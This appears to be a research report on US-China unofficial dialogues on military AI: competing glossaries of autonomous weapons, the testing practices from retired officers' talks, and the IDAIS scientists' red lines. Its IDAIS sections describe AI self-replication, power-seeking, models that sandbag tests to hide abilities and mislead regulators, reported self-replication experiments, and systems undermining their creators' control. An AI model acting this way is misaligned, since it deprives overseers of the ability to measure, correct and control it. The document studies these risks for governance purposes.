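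The teams therefore produced two glossaries, although Forrest called the result a "common glossary" at the webinar. The American team published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) on 30 August. It draws on Pentagon directives, the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms and, where the team found nothing official, the work of scholars. The team warns that none of its definitions is official. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese glossary, has 26 numbered entries and relies on the Chinese armed forces' own dictionary, a military encyclopaedia and national technical standards. Four of its 14 authors worked at military universities or had retired from them.

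Some entries are nearly identical. Both teams describe an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system that performs missions with no human operator aboard. Terms about decisions and command differ more. The American team defines a "decision point" as a moment when a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team found no exact equivalent and offered "decision-making", a process that starts when a commander receives an order and works out what the superior intends. If the two countries promised to keep a human at every decision point, they might disagree about which stages require one.

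Xiao and colleagues counted three Chinese terminology reports by June 2026. The second followed the Munich round of February 2025, where, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine. The nine that Brookings added that March are:

- catastrophic risk and existential risk
- AI controllability and AI governability
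- intentional escalation and unintentional escalation
- out of control AI-powered military crisis
- strategic stability
- dual-use technology

The American team set numerical thresholds for two of these terms. It defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An existential risk has the same thresholds, applied to the whole world. These thresholds are unusually low, because most writers on existential risk mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

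The third Chinese report covers one term, loss of control. Tsinghua CISS published it on 20 January 2026, the same day the American team added another entry to its glossary.

### Autonomous weapon systems

The American team took its definition of an autonomous weapon system from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The term covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they don't need the operator's input to attack. The Pentagon wrote this definition in 2012 and kept it when it revised the directive in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

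The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published version of the directive, permits weapons that are autonomous in this sense if they meet its standard of appropriate human judgment. Most must also pass the review by senior officials, but the Pentagon exempts some defensive systems, including supervised weapons that protect ships and bases from sudden attacks by firing at objects such as incoming missiles.

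The Chinese team's entry on autonomous weapons contains no definition at all. It reproduces three paragraphs of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the Chinese government submitted to the UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva. Those paragraphs explain what autonomy is for and argue against a general ban. Elsewhere in its glossary, the team lists five features that, according to the same paper, mark an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

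1. **Lethality.** It carries a payload sufficient to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

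China proposed a treaty to prohibit weapons with all five features. It calls a weapon "acceptable" if it always stays under human control, humans can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war.

The definition used determines whether the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that China bought in the 1990s, counts as autonomous. The Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. Its crew choose when and where to launch it, but not which radar it will hit. Under the Pentagon's definition, it is an autonomous weapon system because it selects and attacks a target without an operator after launch.

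The result is different under the Chinese list, because the Harpy lacks two of the five features. It is lethal, and its designers built it to work without human direction after launch. If the crew can't call it back, it has the third feature as well. But it attacks only radars, so it does not kill regardless of target, and it does not learn. China's proposed ban would therefore not cover it. A Harpy that nobody can recall is not "acceptable" either, since humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. China's paper doesn't explain how to treat weapons that fall between the two categories.

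If the two presidents promised not to use autonomous weapon systems without defining the term, American officials would expect China to retire its Harpies, while China could keep them and believe it was honouring the agreement. The Pentagon's definition also covers ship-defence guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, which the US Navy would not want to give up. If both presidents adopted the Chinese definition, they could sign the promise and retire almost nothing, because a weapon that kills regardless of target already violates the laws of war, and few commanders would want one that they could neither predict nor stop.

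Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, makes a similar criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that because a weapon must have all five features, the ban would exclude many of the autonomous weapons China is developing. He found the five-feature test unchanged in China's contributions to the UN talks through 2025. In a study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates told interviewers that because technology is advancing so quickly, the definition isn't narrow. They may be right about the technology, but a weapon with no human involvement would still need the other four features to be banned.

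Neither government is pressing for a strict ban. Mako reports that 156 states backed a UN resolution in November 2025 calling for urgent work towards a binding agreement. China abstained and the United States voted against it.

The American definition may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the definition cover the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Adopting this definition would widen the gap between the two countries, since China, in its paper, asks negotiators to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload".

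### Control, judgment and interaction

The Chinese definition of autonomous weapons is narrower than the American one, but the Chinese team asks for more human control than the Pentagon does.

The Pentagon requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise before a weapon is launched. An officer who launches a Harpy into an area known to contain only enemy radars has used judgment, even if nobody can influence what happens next. Tsinghua CISS gives "human control" as another name for controllability, which means that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate an AI system, so a Harpy that nobody can recall does not meet its definition.

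The same difference appears in the entries on "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats often use. The American team borrows its definition from the American scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions, to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful, and to have proper training and a well-tested weapon. The officer with the Harpy could arguably meet all of these conditions at launch. The Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term and offers its own understanding, in which humans confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. A Harpy would not meet this standard because no one confirms its actions at those points.

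Chinese experts can expect extensive human control while their government proposes only a narrow ban, because China wants each country to decide for itself how to regulate weapons outside the ban. The experts' entry doesn't bind the Chinese armed forces, and Mako reads China's official statements as closer to supervising a weapon than to approving each attack. Any joint promise to keep humans in control of military AI would need to specify which meaning of control applies.

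The American team defines "human-machine interaction" as what operators do with unmanned systems to achieve a mission's goals. The Chinese team uses the broader meaning from computer science, which covers any exchange of information between people and computers, including speech recognition and virtual reality. China's 2022 paper calls for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle. This requirement is hard to apply under the American definition when a weapon is still in the laboratory and has no mission, whereas under the Chinese definition an engineer typing at a keyboard would meet it.

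### Loss of control

In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a military lawyer on the Chinese team, writes that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. He therefore wrote one, using a Chinese framework on AI safety as a guide. He defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

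The American entry covers only situations in which humans can't direct or oversee the system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. Li's "or" makes his definition much wider. A delivery robot that keeps taking wrong turns would qualify because it isn't doing what its owners intended, even if they could switch it off at any moment. Li also quotes a passage from the safety framework about terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which most American specialists would call misuse. If the two governments promised to warn each other about loss of control without defining it, China might expect reports of events that American officials hadn't thought to include.

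Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding when a state is responsible for an armed group. "Overall control" means the state finances, trains or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The choice of test would matter after an accident involving AI. A government that had planned a drone swarm's mission could have overall control of the swarm, but it would not have effective control of a strike that went wrong unless it had ordered that strike.

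### Whether a glossary changes anything

Forrest told the webinar that in an "instantaneous environment" there may be no time to discover that two people are using one word for different things. If a Harpy-like weapon destroyed an American radar, a Chinese official could say that no unacceptable autonomous weapon was involved, which would be true by China's definition. An American who heard only "no autonomous weapon" and applied the Pentagon's definition would think the official was lying. An adviser who had read both glossaries could explain the difference before anyone acted on the misunderstanding.

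Dong makes the more modest claim that the teams could still discuss terms when poor relations made it hard to discuss substance, and that their disagreements showed where they perceived risks differently. This helped the dialogue, whether or not anyone in government reads the result.

The main objection is that definitions don't restrain anyone. The Pentagon's AI policy became more permissive even though its definition of an autonomous weapon stayed the same from 2012 into 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes how the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

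A glossary also helps only when the two sides misunderstand each other. China's five features look like a negotiating position, since they let the government support a ban while keeping nearly all its options. American officials could understand the list perfectly and still object to it. Dong (2025) made a similar point in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, arguing that defining the risks of AI has become a new arena of international competition, in which countries and companies promote the accounts that suit them. She thinks this competition can still help people learn about an uncertain technology.

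There is little sign that governments have used the glossary. Brookings reported the principle in the presidents' November 2024 nuclear statement before either team's glossary was out, which counts against Forrest's claim that the glossary led to the statement. Neither team's 2024 glossary has an entry on nuclear command. China (2025), in a paper to the UN weapons talks a year after the statement, offered no new definition and did not mention the glossary. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still found no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums. Officials may have read the glossaries privately, but in the documented cases of borrowing, the experts borrowed from governments.

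The experts have more room where governments have not yet taken a position, as Li had with loss of control. Sun suggests another such task in the Xiao and colleagues collection. He wants China and the United States to extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and proposes that unofficial dialogues start working out which ones.

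## Retired officers' talks on testing and limiting military AI

Participants in a second dialogue on military AI had the same trouble with definitions. Jack Shanahan, who joined around 2020 after retiring from the US Air Force, recalls that the Americans and Chinese were "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons. They saw the difference only when both sides wrote down their definitions. For instance, an American might say "system" where the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform".

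Shanahan told a reporter this in May 2024, before leaving for a meeting of the group in Thailand. DefenseScoop's resulting article, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, is the main public account of the talks. It lacks the Chinese view because its sources are Shanahan and a former senior US official who asked not to be named.

### Hosts and participants

DefenseScoop doesn't name the hosts, but other documents identify them as INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Shanahan is a fellow. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) describes an "INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue", mainly about the safety of military AI, that convened a working group in Thailand that May. INHR is a nonprofit registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva. Its founding president, Eric Richardson, leads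 its work on AI. He is a former American diplomat who worked on China and North Korea, according to the Institute for China-America Studies' biography *Eric Richardson*.

The Chinese partner is probably the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Founders Pledge, a charity that helps fund the talks, lists €115,000 for a session on AI and biology organised by INHR and CACDA. It also identifies DefenseScoop's anonymous source as a participant in that dialogue. CACDA may have co-hosted the whole series or only the session on AI and biology.

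These talks overlap somewhat with the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. CACDA's secretary-general was on its Chinese team in 2020, and Founders Pledge lists a $100,000 grant for it as well. If an idea from one of these dialogues later appeared in government, it would be hard to tell which one it came from.

The talks are called "trilateral" because they have an American, a Chinese and an international delegation. INHR lists participants from 13 countries, including Russia and India. INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), an invitation to an event at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, dates the dialogue to 2018. DefenseScoop's anonymous source says someone proposed AI as a topic at about that time. The series may therefore be a year older than the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, but its hosts seem to have changed, and there is no public list of rounds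 to show how often it has met.

None of these documents mentions a serving officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). INHR describes the participants as retired generals, diplomats, subject specialists and people from the private sector. Zhang Ling, a Chinese speaker at its UN event, had retired from the National Defense University, the PLA's senior academy. Serving officials may still have taken part, since INHR does not say that the diplomats are retired, and DefenseScoop's anonymous source calls one Chinese participant "a Chinese official".

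The American team has clear access to its own government. It met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. The former official could only "hope" that the Chinese participants did something similar. He was sure that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but he didn't mind, because he thought a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach the Chinese government faster.

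### From a code of conduct to testing

When Shanahan joined, the participants were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, probably the draft in the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. The Centre, a mediation organisation in Geneva, convened Chinese, American and international experts for two years to see whether they could agree on limits before AI-enabled weapons became too common to restrict. Its description of the delegations and their purpose closely matches CNAS's later account of the testing talks, which suggests that the talks on the code and those on testing were stages of one series.

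According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agreed only that "considering restrictions such as those outlined" in the draft could make these systems safer. That commits them to very little, since a government can consider a restriction and then reject it.

The group then moved "from principles to practice", as the former official puts it. In one exercise, a weapon from one of two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hit the other's aircraft and killed the pilot. An algorithm had malfunctioned, and the firing country's team had to convince the other side that the strike was unintentional. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the real one. The firing country would have a chance of being believed only if it had done extensive work on safety and transparency beforehand.

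The former official thinks this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles. That may be true of the participants, but it doesn't describe Chinese experts in general well. For example, the five-level scale of weapon autonomy in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was a Chinese proposal.

Neither man described an exercise in which two unmanned systems meet. Leaders might find it easier not to respond to such an incident, because no pilot would have died.

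### Why testing is a promising and difficult subject

Military AI is harder to test than conventional weapons. Engineers can fire a conventional shell on a range and measure where it lands. A system that learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures may pass every test on similar pictures and then fail in snow, or when the enemy paints its tanks differently. Often nobody can explain the failure by reading the software. An update can also change how the system behaves, so earlier results may no longer apply.

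Testing is a promising subject because each side wants reliable weapons for its own reasons. As the former official says, "nobody wants a weapon system to do something it wasn't intended to do." A commander who can't predict a drone swarm may lose his own troops to it. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) argues that the American armed forces need rigorous ways to check that AI systems comply with military policy and fit future plans for fighting. Better testing is also easier to discuss than a ban because it doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon.

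Test data are hard to share because they reveal what a system can and cannot do. If the US Navy learned that a Chinese targeting system fails in heavy rain, or mistakes a certain decoy for a warship, it would know how to defeat it. Advice on testing could also help a rival build more effective weapons. The two sides can reduce both problems by discussing methods and keeping the results secret, which is broadly what this group has done. But knowing the other side's methods gives only limited reassurance, because a government could publish an excellent testing procedure and skip it when a war seemed close. A country that lost a pilot would also want to see the test results.

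During a discussion of acceptable error rates, one Chinese participant suggested a "75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he found a 25% risk of an accident acceptable. He asked in reply whether the result would be one dead American. The former official acknowledges that the participant may have been joking. The remark was in bad taste, and the 75% figure meant little without a statement of what it measured, since a 25% chance of an accident each time a weapon fires is very different from a 25% chance over its service life.

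### The 22 model practices

The American team hoped to finish its proposed testing standards in Thailand, but the work continued until December 2024. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the result, a white paper by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts after nearly two years of discussion. Russians had attended earlier meetings, but CNAS doesn't list them among those who completed the paper. A fuller text of the practices, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, uses an abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The experts want armed forces and governments to:

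- test systems in conditions as close as possible to those of real operations, adding synthetic data where real data are scarce
- keep testing until a system retires, including before each move to a different operational environment
- find out whether operators can actually supervise the system under operational conditions
- check during testing whether the system can be used lawfully
- use "red teams", which attack a system's design and assumptions, to find errors before deployment
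- take special care with weapons that keep learning in the field
- consider common standards for investigating serious incidents
- publish parts of their testing process, where national security allows
- follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience, which means proceeding with "caution, pause, and review"

Like the Pentagon's standard of appropriate human judgment, the practice on supervision may not require anyone to approve each strike. Testers should ensure that the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting is under "complete control", which sounds stricter than the Pentagon's standard, but the practice requires only that humans remain responsible for targeting decisions.

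The experts did not propose banning weapons that keep learning, although the Chinese government lists this ability among the five features of an unacceptable weapon. They warned that such a weapon can drift into a state nobody has tested and that learning in the field gives hackers another way in. The practices set no numerical limits. For systems that include generative AI, errors in critical functions must stay within "negligible limits", which each military would have to define.

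The practice on incidents comes from a problem the former official had described to DefenseScoop. China would probably not let the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate an accident involving a Chinese weapon, and the United States would be just as unwilling to let Chinese investigators in. He wanted standards that would let each side trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The published version is weaker. It lists matters that the standards "may include", such as which incidents deserve an investigation, whether foreigners take part, who sees classified information and how much the public learns. The list gives negotiators a useful agenda but leaves the hard choices to governments.

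The practices offer little support for Shanahan's claim about the presidents' 2024 nuclear statement. He gave AI in nuclear command and control as a reason for holding the talks, but the practices barely cover nuclear weapons. The closest is a recommendation to look for catastrophic errors in "strategic command and control systems". CNAS also dates the paper to December 2024, a month after the statement. The group may have done important work on nuclear control that isn't in the paper.

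There is also little evidence that the practices changed what either military does. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already required realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so similar American practice today would not show that the dialogue had any effect. CNAS's summary names no individual signatories or Chinese institution, so it is hard to judge who in Beijing would defend the paper.

### AI and biological weapons

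In Thailand the group also discussed the use of AI to create biological weapons. The former official worried about biological design tools, AI models that can propose new proteins or other molecules. Someone could combine one with a chatbot that explains how to use it, and tools that help chemists find drugs might also help terrorists find poisons. The working group continued through 2025 in Geneva, Shanghai and online. Chinese, American and Indian experts were due to launch its 20 recommendations at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 12 December, according to INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025).

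One recommendation is that governments require companies that make DNA to order to screen both the sequence and the customer. Another is that governments build the capacity to test advanced models for dangerous biological abilities, but not confirm a danger in the laboratory if doing so could create the hazard. A third is that they consider limiting open access to some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The fourth is that each government name an official technical contact for other governments on AI safety, including biological risks. This last proposal resembles the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up nine months later, but the resemblance meets only the first of the four tests of transfer.

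This paper is better evidence of Chinese support than the one on testing because Chinese organisations endorsed it, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CACDA is not listed as an endorser. CNAS experts helped draft the paper, but CNAS is not listed either because it does not endorse such documents as an institution.

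### Other military AI channels

Several other series have covered military AI, mostly in connection with nuclear weapons. The Normandy P5 Initiative has brought together non-government experts from the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France since 2021. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the initiative devoted one session to AI in nuclear command and control in December 2023 and held an online meeting on AI and nuclear weapons in June 2024.

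The Initiative's other convener is the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. Its *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* records an appeal from a Geneva roundtable, probably the one in December 2023, for the five governments to declare jointly that they would keep a human in the loop of nuclear command. If that date is right, the appeal came 11 months before Biden and Xi's statement, which makes it harder to credit any single dialogue with the idea. The experts met again in Geneva in December 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy reports that they generally welcomed recent affirmations of human control but expressed conflicting views, and it does not present its summary as a consensus.

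INHR supports unofficial talks on AI and nuclear risk among the same five countries, according to an author's biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A separate US-China dialogue on strategic security, organised by the Grandview Institute in China and the British mediation group Inter Mediate, met in Beijing for the third time in December 2025. The meeting's subjects included the effects of AI on nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), a Hong Kong foundation that supported it. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue still works with Chinese experts too, but its more recent series pairs them with Europeans. It held four of these dialogues with CISS in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

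### Shanahan's account of a Chinese shift

In September 2026 Shanahan told NPR that he had noticed a change among Chinese participants as AI advanced and its risks became clearer. He said that they see China as the underdog, and that for the first time he was hearing them admit it was behind in some areas but argue that AI was "too important not to have these dialogues".

This is one American's impression, in his own paraphrase. Samm Sacks offers some support, having heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" in the discussions she joined that summer, but she is also American and was describing other dialogues. Even if Shanahan is right, being more willing to talk doesn't necessarily mean being more willing to accept limits. A country that is behind has good reason both to learn how the leader tests its systems and to refuse restrictions that would keep it behind. NPR reported that when American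 AI companies called that same month for a global agreement to slow the most advanced work, the idea was poorly received in China.

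## Scientists' meetings on losing control of advanced AI

The military dialogues took several years to take up loss of control of AI, but computer scientists started with it when they began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The participants publish a signed statement after every meeting. These statements are not bilateral agreements, because Canadians, Britons, Singaporeans and others take part alongside Americans and Chinese, but outsiders can compare their wording with what governments and companies later adopted.

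### Founders, funders and signatories

According to IDAIS, four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner, signed the second, third and fourth statements.

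The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings. The Forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It takes no money from corporate AI labs. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on AI risk, recommended two grants to the Forum totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

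Several signatories have close ties to governments. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who first led the Chinese team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, signed the same three. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call Xue an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy.

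The former officials from other countries include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sana Khareghani, who headed the British government's Office for AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, signed in Venice as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. A few signatories held public posts at the time. Ong Chen Hui was a senior executive at Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Wei Kai and Hu Naying worked for CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. Because of them, some of the meetings were closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

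### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS dates its first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, to 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives 18 to 20 October, so 31 October may be when the meeting's statement came out. About 20 people signed the statement, which called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development from creating unacceptable risks.

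The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, was more specific. About two dozen people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gives an explicitly incomplete list of five red lines. Each is only a sentence or two long, so its meaning depends heavily on individual words.

Under the line on self-replication and self-improvement, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A model that could move itself to another computer and run there unaided would cross the line even if it had never done so outside a laboratory. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* describes Chinese experiments in which existing models replicated themselves. Such experiments show that a model crossed the line only if setting up the test doesn't count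 as approving and helping. A company that uses AI to design its next model doesn't cross the line as long as people approve and take some part in the work, but the signatories don't say how large that part must be.

The line on power-seeking covers a system's actions, not its capabilities. Under it, AI should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence". If a company asked an AI agent to repair one program and the agent gave itself control of the entire network, that would be a fairly clear violation. A trading system that makes its owner very rich is a harder case, because the statement doesn't specify when an increase is undue or whether the owner's power counts as the system's.

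Under the text's provision on weapons, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A chatbot could repeat a school textbook without breaking this rule, but it could not guide an amateur through designing a nerve agent. The provision refers to "actors" and doesn't exempt governments, so read literally, it would stop American and Chinese weapons laboratories from using AI to design better nuclear warheads, which neither government seems likely to accept.

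The line on cyberattacks applies to systems able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The signatories give no figure for a serious loss. The line would cover a system that could, on its own, find a flaw in a bank's software, break in and halt payments. It doesn't cover a criminal's use of AI to write part of a malicious program, since a person still runs the attack.

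The line on deception covers only systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their ability or likelihood to cross the other four lines. It would apply to a model that recognises a test of its knowledge of biological weapons and deliberately fails it every time, but not to a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund. This line is the hardest of the five to enforce, because testers would see only a poor score from a model that hid its ability. The limits on other abilities also depend on it, because regulators can't enforce a limit on an ability that a system can hide from them.

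The statement also proposes ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and would have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross a line. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. The signatories also want developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

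On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The executives included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI's account of the meeting. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but don't name any.

### Emergency preparedness and safety assurance

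The third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, covered what governments should do before a system reaches a red line. The Berggruen Institute, which had also paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, provided the venue. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes the full text of the recommendations.

The first was a set of emergency preparedness agreements. States would create an international body where their AI safety authorities could work together. It would make sure each country adopted a minimum set of measures, including registering models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. Experts and safety authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Over time, the body could set standards for checking compliance and penalise countries that failed to comply.

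*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), also from FAR.AI, reports that participants thought highly capable systems were likely within decades and possible almost immediately, so they wanted states to prepare whatever the timescale. This was sensible, because people who disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, as the Brookings-Tsinghua participants still did months later, can agree to have a plan for it. But the statement doesn't provide that plan or settle who could order a shutdown, or what to do if a dangerous model had already spread. Futurism complained that it was also vague about the exact risks and how they might arise.

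The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, is much more detailed. Scientists would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the model has a low probability of causing harm. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case had not covered.

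Early-warning thresholds address a serious weakness in the Beijing list. A rule against self-replication comes too late if regulators only learn that a model can replicate itself after it has done so. The thresholds give them time to act, provided that testers can measure the relevant abilities. The signatories admit that tests provide only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so they also want safety cases.

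The scientists' last request was for independent funds for research on AI safety and verification. This funding would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Some of the research would be on ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets.

### Shanghai and London

By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the scientists were discussing evidence of deception as well as predictions. They wrote in their statement that some AI systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and gave several examples. The title of the Chinese version refers to ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI.

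According to IDAIS, the signatories called on governments to make developers evaluate advanced models rigorously, have red teams attack them, and monitor them before and after release. They also wanted countries to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They called on researchers to learn to build systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't have to add safety afterwards. The scientists again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

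IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for the Shanghai meeting. Zhou Bowen attended as director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that co-hosted the meeting. Two of his researchers are on the list, but he isn't. He may have had to be more careful than they did about what he signed.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the hosts as the Safe AI Forum and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) has the declaration's full text in Chinese and English. This time the scientists concentrated on people who misuse AI. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with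 minimal capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model would have to be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They wanted a legal compact because they didn't think voluntary commitments were enough. They also wanted trusted defenders to get early access to powerful models, so that software could be repaired before attackers exploited it. For biology, they recommended compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and removing dangerous knowledge from the data used to train open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, among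 broader future risks.

This change of subject probably made the London statement easier for governments to accept. Officials in Washington and Beijing can oppose terrorists together without admitting that their own companies might lose control of a model. But the English and Chinese versions differ. The English version counts criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" as non-state actors, while the Chinese version counts people acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a government would therefore count only under the English definition, which could matter if governments ever used the text as a basis for cooperation against hackers. The English version also puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese version at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, probably because of a translation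 error.

### How much the agreement is worth

One objection to the IDAIS statements is that their signatories were already worried about catastrophic risk. Zeng had signed a call to pause giant AI experiments in March 2023, months before the first meeting. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans were creating a "new species" far more powerful than themselves and would be eliminated if they did nothing. If organisers invite people with such views, they will get a statement about catastrophic risk, but it can't show what most Chinese or American AI researchers believe. The Brookings-Tsinghua participants reported that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about whether general AI will arrive at all.

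The organisers also signed their own statements. The signatories in Venice included four people from the Safe AI Forum, the head of FAR.AI and the president of the Berggruen Institute. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a leading American AI company to sign any of the first four statements. Senior people at the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun signed at least one, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent did.

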